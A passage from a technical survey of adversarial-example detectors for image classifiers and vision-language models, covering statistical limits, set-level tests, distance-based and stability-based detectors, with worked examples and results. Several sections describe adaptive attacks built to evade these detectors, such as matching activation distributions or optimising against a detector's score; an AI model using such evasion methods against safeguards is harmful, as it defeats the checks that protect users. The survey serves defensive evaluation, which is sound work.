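A better distance measure would not fully solve this. Li and colleagues also tested four larger networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both normal and foreign images, although a real detector would not have the foreign images to train on. The classifiers still could not cleanly separate normal images from those in the harder foreign collections. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those activations, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better.

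The network's uncertainty is no more reliable as a sign of an anomaly. A classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous picture, and it can confidently label a picture of something absent from its training data. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown an aeroplane.

### A limit on every detector

How well any detector can do depends on how much the distribution of altered inputs, $Q$, differs from that of normal inputs, $P$. The KL divergence measures this difference:

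$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the two densities. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits every possible detector:

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \;\le\; \sqrt{D/2}.$$

If the divergence between the distributions of normal and altered inputs is 0.02 nats, the rates at which a detector flags the two can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A detector that flags 5% of normal inputs can therefore flag at most 15% of altered ones, no matter how much computing power or data it has. Some attacks on control systems and autonomous agents keep their changes within a divergence limit like this.

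The limit applies to a detector that judges one input at a time. For independent inputs the divergences add up, so 100 inputs have a divergence of 2 nats, and the right-hand side becomes 1. Pinsker's inequality then rules nothing out. (A sharper inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, still caps the difference at about 0.93.)

In the two-measurement example, an attacker who adds 0.2 to the first measurement of every input creates a divergence of 0.02 nats. The best possible detector with a false positive rate of 5% catches 7% of these inputs when it judges them one at a time. If it judges 100 together, it catches the attack 64% of the time. Adding 0.2 to the second measurement instead creates a divergence of 200 nats, and the detector needs only one input to catch the attack.

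Pinsker's inequality also limits the attacker. It applies to any yes-or-no question about an input, including whether the classifier gets it wrong, provided that the picture alone determines the correct label. If the distribution of altered pictures diverges from that of natural ones by only 0.02 nats, the classifier's error rate can be at most 10 percentage points higher on the altered pictures. An attack that raises the error rate from 6% to 97% must therefore produce a distribution very different from the natural one.

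Even in the test set attack, where each photograph is natural, the inputs are an unrepresentative selection because the classifier gets all of them wrong. A detector may not be able to use this difference, though. If the photographs have nothing else in common, the detector would need the correct labels to detect them.

### Testing a set of inputs

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to detect adversarial examples by how their distribution differs from that of the training data. They argued that the two distributions must differ, because the model would otherwise classify adversarial examples correctly. This argument holds for a distribution as a whole but not for single inputs, since models also misclassify some natural inputs from the training distribution.

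They used a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. Their test relies on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a function $k$ that scores how similar two inputs are, it compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

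Here $x$ and $x'$ come from a trusted reference set, and $y$ and $y'$ from the suspect set. If both sets follow the same distribution, the MMD is close to zero. A common way to set the threshold is to pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times, and recalculate the MMD for each split. The test raises an alarm if the original MMD exceeds, for example, 95% of the recalculated values, which keeps the false positive rate to about 5%.

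Grosse and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. Sets of 10 to 100 inputs were enough to reveal the attacks of the time, and 50 were often sufficient. They acknowledged that the test can't identify which inputs in a set are adversarial, and that their approach had already been shown by other researchers to be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

Classical two-sample tests can also lose power on high-dimensional data (*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). Later tests for images therefore mostly compare activations. One of them, SAMMD, applies MMD to a network's last hidden layer, and it detected three standard attacks every time when given sets of 30 to 50 images.

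### Attacks that match the normal distribution

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, showed how an attacker can defeat statistical tests on sets of inputs. An earlier attack had altered each image until its activations resembled those of one natural image. This works against detectors that judge single inputs, but the altered images were still unusual as a set, and tests on sets of 100 detected them more than 60% of the time at most layers.

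Kaya and colleagues altered a whole batch of images together, pushing each image towards a chosen wrong label while reducing the MMD between the batch's activations and those of natural images to which the network gives those labels. When they matched activations at only the fifth layer, a test at that layer detected 3% of sets, but a test at the fourteenth detected all of them.

Matching every layer at once avoided this. On CIFAR-10, 97% of the altered images received the intended wrong label. With sets of 300 images, the test on the most successful layer gave a positive result 7% of the time, compared with a false positive rate of up to 5%. A test that used a trained classifier instead of MMD did no better.

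A network can misclassify an input even when its activations look ordinary. A photograph of a ship that has been altered to be classified as a horse still looks like a ship to a person, so it differs greatly from natural pictures of horses. The network's activations preserve almost none of that difference, which leaves a detector that uses only the activations with little information to tell the two apart. Kaya and colleagues used the same technique to disguise house numbers as CIFAR-10 photographs, and a leading detector of out-of-distribution inputs did no better than guessing.

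When Kaya and colleagues gave matching more weight in the attack, SAMMD's detection rate on sets of 300 images fell from 6% to 0.3%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 97% to 58%. SAMMD's detection rate was higher on larger sets, reaching 78% on sets of 1,000 after it was tuned on another 1,000 altered images. The attack succeeded on only 46% of images when the attacker had to prepare them on a different network from the one under attack, and the best layer's test then detected 84% of sets of 100.

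### USAD and its limits

More recent work aims for tests that need smaller sets. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that MMD mainly picks up shifts in the average, whereas adversarial examples also differ in other ways. Its test combines measurements of how widely the network's activations spread across the set and how they vary when random noise is added to each image. The table gives the share of fully adversarial sets that each test detected on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. The adaptive attack tries to fool the classifier while keeping the test's statistic low.

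| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | Standard | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| USAD | Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread alone | Adaptive | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Noise response alone | Adaptive | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| USAD | Adaptive | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

These are strong results, and the combined test holds up much better than either of its parts. USAD did worse against a second adaptive attack, detecting only 44.8% of sets of 50. This attack followed a method from Carlini and Wagner that also minimises the L2 size of the perturbation. A recent detector that judges images singly caught none of these adversarial examples. The results call for some caution because Zhou and colleagues designed both evaluations of their own method. Kaya and colleagues' attack brought three detectors close to chance level, even though the detectors' designers had tested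 them against adaptive attacks and claimed that they were secure.

An attacker can also make a set harder to detect by mixing in ordinary images. Every image in the table is adversarial, but real traffic would mix attacks with ordinary inputs. Zhou and colleagues tested such mixtures using a standard attack with a larger perturbation limit of 8/255. When 10% of the images were adversarial, USAD detected 65% of sets of 50 and 96% of sets of 1,000. At 5%, it detected only 40% of the sets of 1,000, and at 1 to 2% its detection rate was little higher than its false positive rate.

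When a test compares a set of inputs with a trusted reference set, halving the share of adversarial inputs means the test needs roughly four times as many inputs to be equally reliable, and the reference set has to grow as well. An attacker who needs only one success, such as someone who alters a single road sign, may never supply a set to test.

A two-sample test can raise an alarm for any change in the inputs, including a harmless one. Zhou and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10. The spread measurement flagged 9.75% of these harmless sets and the noise measurement flagged 7.77%, against a target of 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% of the harmless sets caused an alarm, both measurements still detected more than 99% of adversarial sets, though only against the standard attack. An operator needs examples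 of the expected harmless changes to set such a threshold.

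## Detectors that measure distance from normal data

Most detectors judge one input at a time by comparing it with a summary of normal data. The builder makes the summary from clean training examples, then scores other clean examples and sets the threshold so that the detector flags a small share of them, such as 5%. This procedure needs no attacked examples, so the detector might catch attacks that nobody has invented yet. It works only if attacks push inputs out of the normal region of the space where the detector measures distance. Several well-known detectors do learn from attacked examples in their last step, which makes their results harder to interpret.

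### Unusual directions in pixel space

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) based one of the earliest detectors on principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The builder subtracts the average training image from every training image and computes the principal components, ordered from most to least variation. In photographs, the first components are broad areas of light and dark, and the last are fine pixel-by-pixel patterns. A new image $x$ then gets a coefficient for each component:

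$$c_i = \frac{u_i^\top (x - \bar{x})}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average training image, $u_i$ is the $i$-th component, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training images along it. Dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ puts all the coefficients on the same scale. The anomaly score is the variance of the coefficients of the last components.

The detector relies on the assumption that attacks change images along directions in which normal images hardly vary, where even a small change produces an extreme coefficient.

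Miller, Wang and Kesidis report in *When Not to Classify* (2017) that Carlini and Wagner later found this score effective on handwritten digits but practically useless on CIFAR-10. Digits are an easy case because the pixels near the edge of the image are almost always black, so some components have almost no variance and any change along them stands out.

### Density and dimension among activations

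Later detectors mostly moved from pixels to activations. Feinman and colleagues (2017) used the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the logits. They stored the activations of the training images, sorted by class. When the network assigns a new image to class $c$, the detector computes a kernel density:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z - z_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

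Here $z$ is the new image's list of activations, the $z_i$ are those of the $n_c$ training images in class $c$, and $\sigma$ sets how close a training image must be to count. A close training image adds almost 1 to the sum and a distant one almost 0, so $K$ is roughly the share of the class that lies nearby. The detector flags the image if $K$ is too low. This assumes that an attack moves an image just over the decision boundary, to where its new class has few training images.

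Miller and colleagues rebuilt this detector and tested it on Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.975 on digits and 0.827 on CIFAR-10. They also tested a stronger attack from Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small L2 change that still fools the classifier. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the images attacked this way had a higher density than the originals, contrary to the detector's assumption. The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. In Feinman and colleagues' final version, by contrast, the density was one input to a classifier trained on attacked examples.

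Ma and colleagues (2018) measured the shape of the data around an input instead of the density. They used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data seem to fill near a given point. In data that fill $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^m$. If $m$ is large, most neighbours therefore lie close to the outer edge of the neighbourhood. The estimate uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours in a batch of clean examples:

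$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Four neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give an LID of 3.9, while four at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1 give 22.6. Doubling all the distances would change neither result, so LID does not measure how far the input is from its neighbours.

Ma and colleagues expected attacked inputs to have a high LID because normal data lie near a surface with relatively few dimensions, and an attack that leaves the surface can go in many more directions. They computed LID at every layer of the network and trained a logistic regression on these values, using both normal and attacked examples. The detector therefore depends on known attacks, even though LID can be computed without them.

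### A Mahalanobis score worked through

Lee and colleagues (2018) summarised each class by the mean of its activations, $\mu_c$. To fit the detector, the builder subtracts from each training image's activations the mean for its class, and computes a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from what is left. The matrix records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

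$$M(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

Suppose that a network has only two activations in this layer, with a mean of (3, 5) for cats and (8, 1) for trucks. Each activation has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For an image that differs from a class mean by $a$ in the first activation and $b$ in the second, the squared distance works out as

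$$\frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.6\,ab}{0.36}.$$

An image with activations (4, 6) and another with activations (4, 4) both lie 1.41 from the cat mean in ordinary distance. The first differs from the mean by (1, 1) and scores 0.4/0.36, or about 1.1. The second differs by (1, −1) and scores 3.6/0.36, which is 10. Measured from the truck mean, they score 203 and 123, so the cat mean is the nearest for both. If the activations are Gaussian, 57% of ordinary cats score higher than the first image, but only 0.7% score higher than the second. A threshold of 6 gives a false positive rate of about 5%, accepts the first image and flags the second. The second image is suspicious because one activation is above the cat mean while the other is below it.

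The method assumes that every class follows a Gaussian distribution of the same shape. Lee and colleagues also combined the scores from several layers, and they too chose the weights with a logistic regression trained on attacked examples.

Like any detector that uses only activations, this one would accept a picture of a truck if an attack moved the picture's activations to the middle of the cat cloud.

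### Traces of the original class

Miller and colleagues reasoned that an image with a small perturbation should still resemble its original class. Its activations might then be too unusual for the class that the network has chosen and too typical of another one. Their detector looks for both signs at once:

1. For each class, the builder fits a joint probability density to the activations of a layer. In layers whose activations cannot be negative, the density is a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the logarithms of the activations.
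2. For a new image, the detector takes the class that the network chose and finds which of the other classes gives the activations the highest density. That second class is its guess at the original.
3. It turns the two densities into probabilities that add up to 1, called $P$, and rescales the network's own probabilities for the two classes in the same way to get $Q$.
4. The anomaly score is the KL divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$.

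Suppose the network classifies an altered picture of a truck as a cat, with $Q$ = 99% cat and 1% truck, but the density of its activations is three times higher for trucks than for cats. $P$ is then 25% cat and 75% truck, and the score is 2.9 nats. If the density had instead been 99 times higher for cats, the score would have been zero.

This score depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so an image that is very improbable under both classes can still score zero if the ratio matches the network's probabilities. The detector therefore measures disagreement between two ways of classifying the image more than distance from normal data.

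The best version modelled activations in pairs, because an attack may disturb only a few of them. It also gave extra weight to confusions that the classifier rarely makes on clean images, and took the highest score from several layers. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 against the single-step attack was 0.927, compared with 0.827 for Feinman and colleagues' density. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 81% of attacked images with a false positive rate of 12%. It did much worse, with an AUC of 0.71, when that attack was set to make its smallest changes, although the attack then fooled the classifier only 31% of the time.

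One experiment is a good reason to try a simple method first. An attack on handwritten digits turned a few dark pixels white. The detector's earlier version, which modelled all the activations of a layer jointly, had an AUC of 0.94. Miller and colleagues got 0.97 by counting the separate white regions in the image, since a normal digit is usually a single connected stroke. Modelling the activations in pairs raised the detector's AUC to 0.989.

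The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. Miller and colleagues ran one test with a perfect-knowledge attacker, on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 14%. At most about 25% of attempts both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. But their attack changed one pixel value at a time by a fixed amount and kept the changes that helped. This crude search can easily get stuck, so a better attack might well succeed more often.

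### Detectors trained on known attacks

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise adversarial examples as a separate class. Grosse and colleagues, who also used the maximum mean discrepancy to test sets of inputs, trained a classifier on the usual classes, attacked it to produce adversarial examples, and then trained a new classifier with an extra class for those examples. The system rejects any input that the new classifier puts in the extra class.

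Metzen and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained their small detector network on every training image and an attacked copy of it. On CIFAR-10, the detector worked best against most attacks when it was attached to a middle layer of the classifier. At that depth the classifier has extracted some abstract features but still keeps the full spatial detail of the image.

They also tested each detector on attacks it had not been trained on. The table gives each detector's accuracy on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, where guessing would again score 50%.

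| Attack used in training | Accuracy on the same attack | Lowest accuracy on another attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 89% | 61% |
| Repeated steps, L-infinity | 87% | 66% |
| Repeated steps, L2 | 90% | 61% |
| Nearest boundary, L2 | 85% | 81% |
| Nearest boundary, L-infinity | 91% | 81% |

Detectors trained on attacks that search for the nearest decision boundary worked on all the other attacks in the table. On CIFAR-10, however, these detectors generalised poorly, and detectors trained on attacks that take repeated steps did better. A builder can't tell in advance which known attack will make the best training set.

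The two approaches also fail in different ways. A detector fitted only to normal data can flag a new kind of attack, but it will also flag harmless novelty. Miller and colleagues showed this by adding random noise with the same average and spread as the attack's changes to clean digits. When Feinman and colleagues' density detector, fitted to noise-free digits, had to accept the noisy digits as well as the clean ones, its AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.783. A trained detector can learn to accept noise if its unattacked training images contain some. But it learns the traces of particular attacks, so an attack that leaves different traces may get past it.

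In 2017, neither approach was clearly ahead. Miller and colleagues quote figures from Carlini and Wagner showing that Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 81% of CIFAR-10 images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, with a false positive rate of 28%. Miller and colleagues' own detector caught the same share with a false positive rate of 12%. Again, the attacker did not know about either detector.

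Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker with perfect knowledge. The attack combined the gradients of the classifier and the detector, and changed each colour value by at most one level out of 255. With the right balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, it cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30% while the detector did little better than chance. They then trained a detector against such attacks, generating new ones throughout training. Its accuracy stayed above 70% whatever balance the attacker chose. This is an improvement, but a detector that is wrong on up to 30% of such a test set is still a weak defence.

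### Geometric scores in vision-language models

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the older scores to vision-language models, which process images and text together. It compares an image's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, with the embeddings of a random batch of clean images. The paper tests kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance (with one mean for all clean images instead of one for each class) and the average distance to the 10 nearest neighbours.

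They argue that attacks push embeddings away from the surface near which clean embeddings lie, and prove that an attacked embedding is then further, on average, from a random clean one. The proof assumes that attacked embeddings are more than three times as far from the surface as any clean embedding can be. The result follows mostly from that assumption, so evidence that the scores are useful has to come from the experiments.

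The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Results were close to perfect on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With the convolutional version of CLIP, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC of at least 0.996 on five image datasets, and it flagged at most 1.6% of clean images when set to catch 95% of the attacks. Nearest-neighbour distance uses no attacked examples, whereas the LID version used a logistic regression trained on examples of the attack under test.

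One attack evaded detection much better. It targeted the fused representation in which the models ALBEF and TCL combine image and text, instead of the image embedding. On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC of only 0.52 for ALBEF. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, it had an AUC of 0.33 for TCL, which means that, contrary to the theory's prediction, the attacked images were usually closer to clean images than other clean images were.

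Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then let the attacker add the detector's score to its objective, but it had to use a different batch of clean images than the detector used. The table shows the AUC on Flickr30k.

| Model and target of the attack | Neighbour distance, standard attack | Neighbour distance, adaptive attack | LID, standard attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional), image embedding | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
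| CLIP (transformer), image embedding | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ALBEF, fused representation | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Neighbour distance drops from near perfection to between 0.51 and 0.68 in the first three rows, which makes the paper's conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust hard to accept for that measure. LID holds up better on most models, but in the last row the adaptive attack is easier to detect than the standard one, which casts doubt on the test. This should never happen, because an attacker who knows the detector could use the standard attack instead. Either the adaptive attack was poorly optimised or the comparison is uneven. For ALBEF, the adaptive test used smaller batches and fewer neighbours.

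### Features from a sparse autoencoder

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from those features. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on 500,000 images.

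SAEgis reports almost no difference in reconstruction error between clean and attacked images, although an autoencoder should reconstruct activations less accurately when they are unlike those it learned from. It therefore bases its anomaly score on features chosen using attacked examples. It passes 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model and selects the 256 features whose activity rises most under attack. The anomaly score is the average number of these features active in each part of a new image.

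The threshold is set using clean images alone, with a target false positive rate of 2%. Only 100 images were used, so the two or three highest scores practically determine it. Each test then used 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The researchers report precision (the share of flagged images that were attacked) and the true positive rate, and the false positive rates in this table can be calculated from those two figures. Each range covers all the tests in that setting.

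| Setting | One layer: attacks caught | One layer: clean images flagged | Three layers: attacks caught | Three layers: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset and attack | 79–99% | 1–3% | 91–100% | 0–5% |
| New dataset | 66–98% | 0–41% | 90–100% | 1–22% |
| New attack | 28–58% | 1–3% | 90–99% | 0–2% |

Combining three layers made SAEgis much better at detecting new attacks. The researchers chose the features using an older attack and tested them on two newer, stronger ones. Most of the improvement came from an early layer of the vision encoder, which responds to textures and edges and caught 83 to 98% of the new attacks on its own. However, the two newer attacks activate nearly the same features at that layer, so they are not really independent tests.

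The threshold transferred less well. When the detector was fitted to medical images and then used on ordinary photographs, its false positive rate rose as high as 22%, eleven times the target. A simpler detector, which compared the model's activations with the average activations for clean and attacked images, flagged every clean photograph in some of these tests. An operator who moves such a detector to new data would need to reset the threshold using clean images of the new kind, which takes little effort.

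The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about SAEgis, so its results are comparable with GeoDetect's results against standard attacks but not with those against adaptive attacks.

### Disagreement between a teacher and its students

Factories use a type of anomaly detector that is trained only on pictures of faultless products. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, adapted it to detect adversarial examples. The "teacher" is a pretrained image network, and several "student" networks learn to reproduce its internal features on clean images. The anomaly score is the L2 distance between the students' output and the teacher's. It should be high for attacked images, because the students were not trained on them.

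Rojas compared this method with LID, the Mahalanobis distance and a detector taken from a generative model, on four image datasets. Against attackers unaware of the detector, the students did better than the other methods on two of the datasets. On the other two they did about as well, but only against large perturbations. Rojas expects the score to be low for small perturbations, and suggests leaving those to methods that make the classifier more robust.

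The perfect-knowledge attacker in the thesis follows gradients that combine the classifier's loss with the anomaly score. The student–teacher detector remained robust on two of the four datasets, while the other detectors, including LID and Mahalanobis, failed on all four. Rojas lists the choice and tuning of the other detectors as a limitation, and success on two of four datasets is limited evidence that a detector is robust. Still, this test was more demanding than the one SAEgis passed, because the attacker had full knowledge.

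### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that uses activations depends on the network it was built for. If the operator replaces the classifier, the new one represents images differently, so the old detector's measurements no longer mean the same thing. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to keep part of the old detector.

GraphRectify is a trained detector, not a measure of distance from normal data. It condenses the activations at four depths of the network into four lists of 128 numbers, computes how similar the lists are to one another, and learns which patterns of similarity indicate an attack. To move it to a new network, the builder keeps the part that recognises these patterns and trains only the part that condenses the activations and a small correction that uses the old network as a reference. The old network must therefore run alongside the new one,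 which adds computation to every decision.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detectors on one iterative attack and tested them on four attacks that tried to fool the classifier and the detector together, each with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs), and three transfers of a detector from one network to another. The adapted detectors had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The old detector without adaptation had an AUC of 0.299, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

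The advantage disappeared when only 1% of the training data was available for the new network. Training from scratch then reached an AUC of 0.789, against 0.764, even though reusing an old detector is most appealing when data is scarce. GraphRectify helped most when the new network had a different design, raising the AUC from 0.781 to 0.850.

An AUC of 0.877 can also make the detector look better than it is. With the threshold fixed at a probability of 0.5, the detector was right only 71% of the time, while the attacks had cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%.

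These figures are still much better than those for GeoDetect's neighbour distance against its adaptive attack, which may be partly because of how the attacks were set up. In every experiment they gave the same fixed weight to fooling the classifier and to evading the detector, whereas Metzen and colleagues found that the balance between the two goals can decide whether an attack succeeds. The most basic attack, a single step along the gradient, was the hardest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.836, and the 100-step attack was the easiest, at 0.912. Extra steps aimed at evading the detector should not make an attack easier to detect, so the steps in the longer attacks probably went mostly towards fooling the classifier.

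## Detectors that test whether a prediction is stable

Some detectors compare an input with a processed copy of itself instead of with normal data. They blur the image, round its colours or add random noise, run the network again, and flag the input if the output changes a lot.

The method assumes that adversarial examples lie closer to a decision boundary than ordinary inputs. Ordinary inputs are also close to a boundary in a few directions, but blur or random noise seldom moves them in one of those directions. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just past the boundary, where even blur or random noise may move it back across.

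In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) explicitly assume that attackers keep perturbations small. They argue that a change people can't see should carry less information than the picture, so noise reduction should destroy the change first. Their detector rounds the pixel values, blurs the more complex images, and flags an input if its label changes. It caught 95% of 21,673 adversarial examples from attackers who didn't know about the defence. Attackers who knew about it succeeded 67% of the time.

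### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured the change in the network's probabilities, which can be large or small whether or not the label changes. They used three kinds of processing, which they call squeezers:

- Reducing the colour depth rounds each value to one of a few levels, such as 32 instead of 256.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels.
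- Non-local means averages each patch of the image with similar patches elsewhere in it.

If $g(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the squeezers, the anomaly score is

$$\max_j\,\|g(x) - g(s_j(x))\|_1.$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences between the two predictions' class probabilities, so the score ranges from 0 to 2. It reaches 2 when the network assigns all its probability to one class before squeezing and to another afterwards. Xu and colleagues take the maximum score across squeezers because different squeezers undo different attacks. Rounding removes faint changes spread over the whole image, while smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels.

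They set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images exceed it, which came to 1.14 on CIFAR-10. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat, and the network gives these (made-up) probabilities:

| Version of the picture | Cat | Dog | Truck | Gap from the submitted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 4% | 95% | 1% | |
| Fewer colour levels | 30% | 68% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Median smoothing | 83% | 15% | 2% | 1.60 |
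| Non-local means | 55% | 43% | 2% | 1.04 |

For median smoothing, the gap is 0.79 + 0.80 + 0.01 = 1.60. This is the largest of the three gaps and exceeds the threshold of 1.14, so the detector flags the picture. Non-local means also restores the label "cat", but its gap is too small to flag the picture on its own.

An attack that barely succeeds can evade the detector for the same reason. If the submitted picture had scored 55% dog and 44% cat, and every squeezer had restored it to 90% cat and 9% dog, the gap would have been only 0.92. The detector would have accepted the picture as a dog.

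The best combinations of squeezers detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8% respectively. The examples came from eleven attacks by zero-knowledge attackers. These detection rates are probably a little high, because Xu and colleagues chose each combination for its results on the same attacks.

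Xu and colleagues also tested a perfect-knowledge attacker on the digits, using an attack that penalises the gap between predictions. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 24 to 44% when it had to produce a particular one. Many of the altered digits looked odd. When the researchers trimmed the finished perturbations so that no change exceeded 0.3, success fell to 1% or less. But trimming tends to spoil a perturbation, so an attack that kept to the limit from the start might have done better.

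### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes a three-part defence that replaces the fixed squeezers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild clean images.

The first is a distance-based detector. It measures the reconstruction error $\|x - r(x)\|_p$, where $r(x)$ is the rebuilt image, and flags inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. This detector misses adversarial examples with a small reconstruction error, so the second part tests stability. It compares the classifier's probabilities for the image, $P$, with those for the rebuilt image, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

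$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence. When a classifier is very confident, a large change in its logits can barely change its probabilities. With two classes, logits of 10 and 0 give a probability of 99.995%, and logits of 6 and 0 still give 99.8%. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a constant before computing the probabilities. Dividing by 10 turns those probabilities into 73% and 65%, which are easier to tell apart.

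The third part, the reformer, passes the rebuilt image to the classifier if no detector has flagged the original. It is meant to remove perturbations too slight to detect.

Meng and Chen counted a defence as successful if it flagged the altered image or labelled it correctly. By this measure, MagNet succeeded on more than 99% of altered digits in nine of ten attacks and 92% in the other. On CIFAR-10, its success rate ranged from 76% to 100%, and accuracy on clean photographs fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The attacker did not know about MagNet in these tests. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites a finding that MagNet is less effective against an attack that minimises the L1 size of the perturbation, even when the attacker is unaware of the defence.

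Attackers who knew the reformer's parameters reduced accuracy to almost zero. Meng and Chen responded by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random for each test, which brought accuracy back to about 81%. The attacker prepared each image against one autoencoder. The attack nearly always worked when the defender picked the same one, which should happen one time in eight, and failed about 93% of the time otherwise. Together, these rates roughly account for the 81%. An attacker who prepared images against all eight at once would be a harder test.

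### Purifying inputs with diffusion models

A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, can replace the autoencoder. The defender adds random noise to an input to drown out any perturbation, then the model removes the noise and fills in the lost detail using what it has learned about normal images. Passing the result to the classifier is called purification. A detector can instead compare the classifier's probabilities before and after the noise is added and removed, as MagNet does with its autoencoder. It can also use the size of the model's correction as an anomaly score, but because the model moves noisy images towards more probable ones, this score measures distance from normal data more than stability.

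Purification works best on small perturbations. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each value, the KL divergence between the noisy versions of the original and altered images is

$$D = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

No later processing can increase this divergence, so Pinsker's inequality limits how differently the system can treat the two images. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.29 gives a divergence of 0.67 nats, so the probability of any given output can differ by at most 58 percentage points between the images. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74 and a divergence of 24 nats, which is too large for the inequality to guarantee anything. Reducing that divergence to 0.02 nats would require a $\sigma$ of almost 9, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so much less noise would already destroy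 the image.

Purification may still work at ordinary noise levels, depending on the attack, because it only has to stop the perturbation from fooling the classifier, not remove it entirely. Testing it properly takes a lot of computation, since an attacker who knows the defence has to compute gradients through many denoising steps and average over the random noise. An attack that uses less computation can fail for that reason alone, making the defence look stronger than it is.

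The generative model must also rebuild clean images well. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested reconstruction with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generative model. Detection worked fairly well on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it was no better than guessing because the GAN could not accurately rebuild even unaltered photographs.

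### The direction in which noise moves the logits

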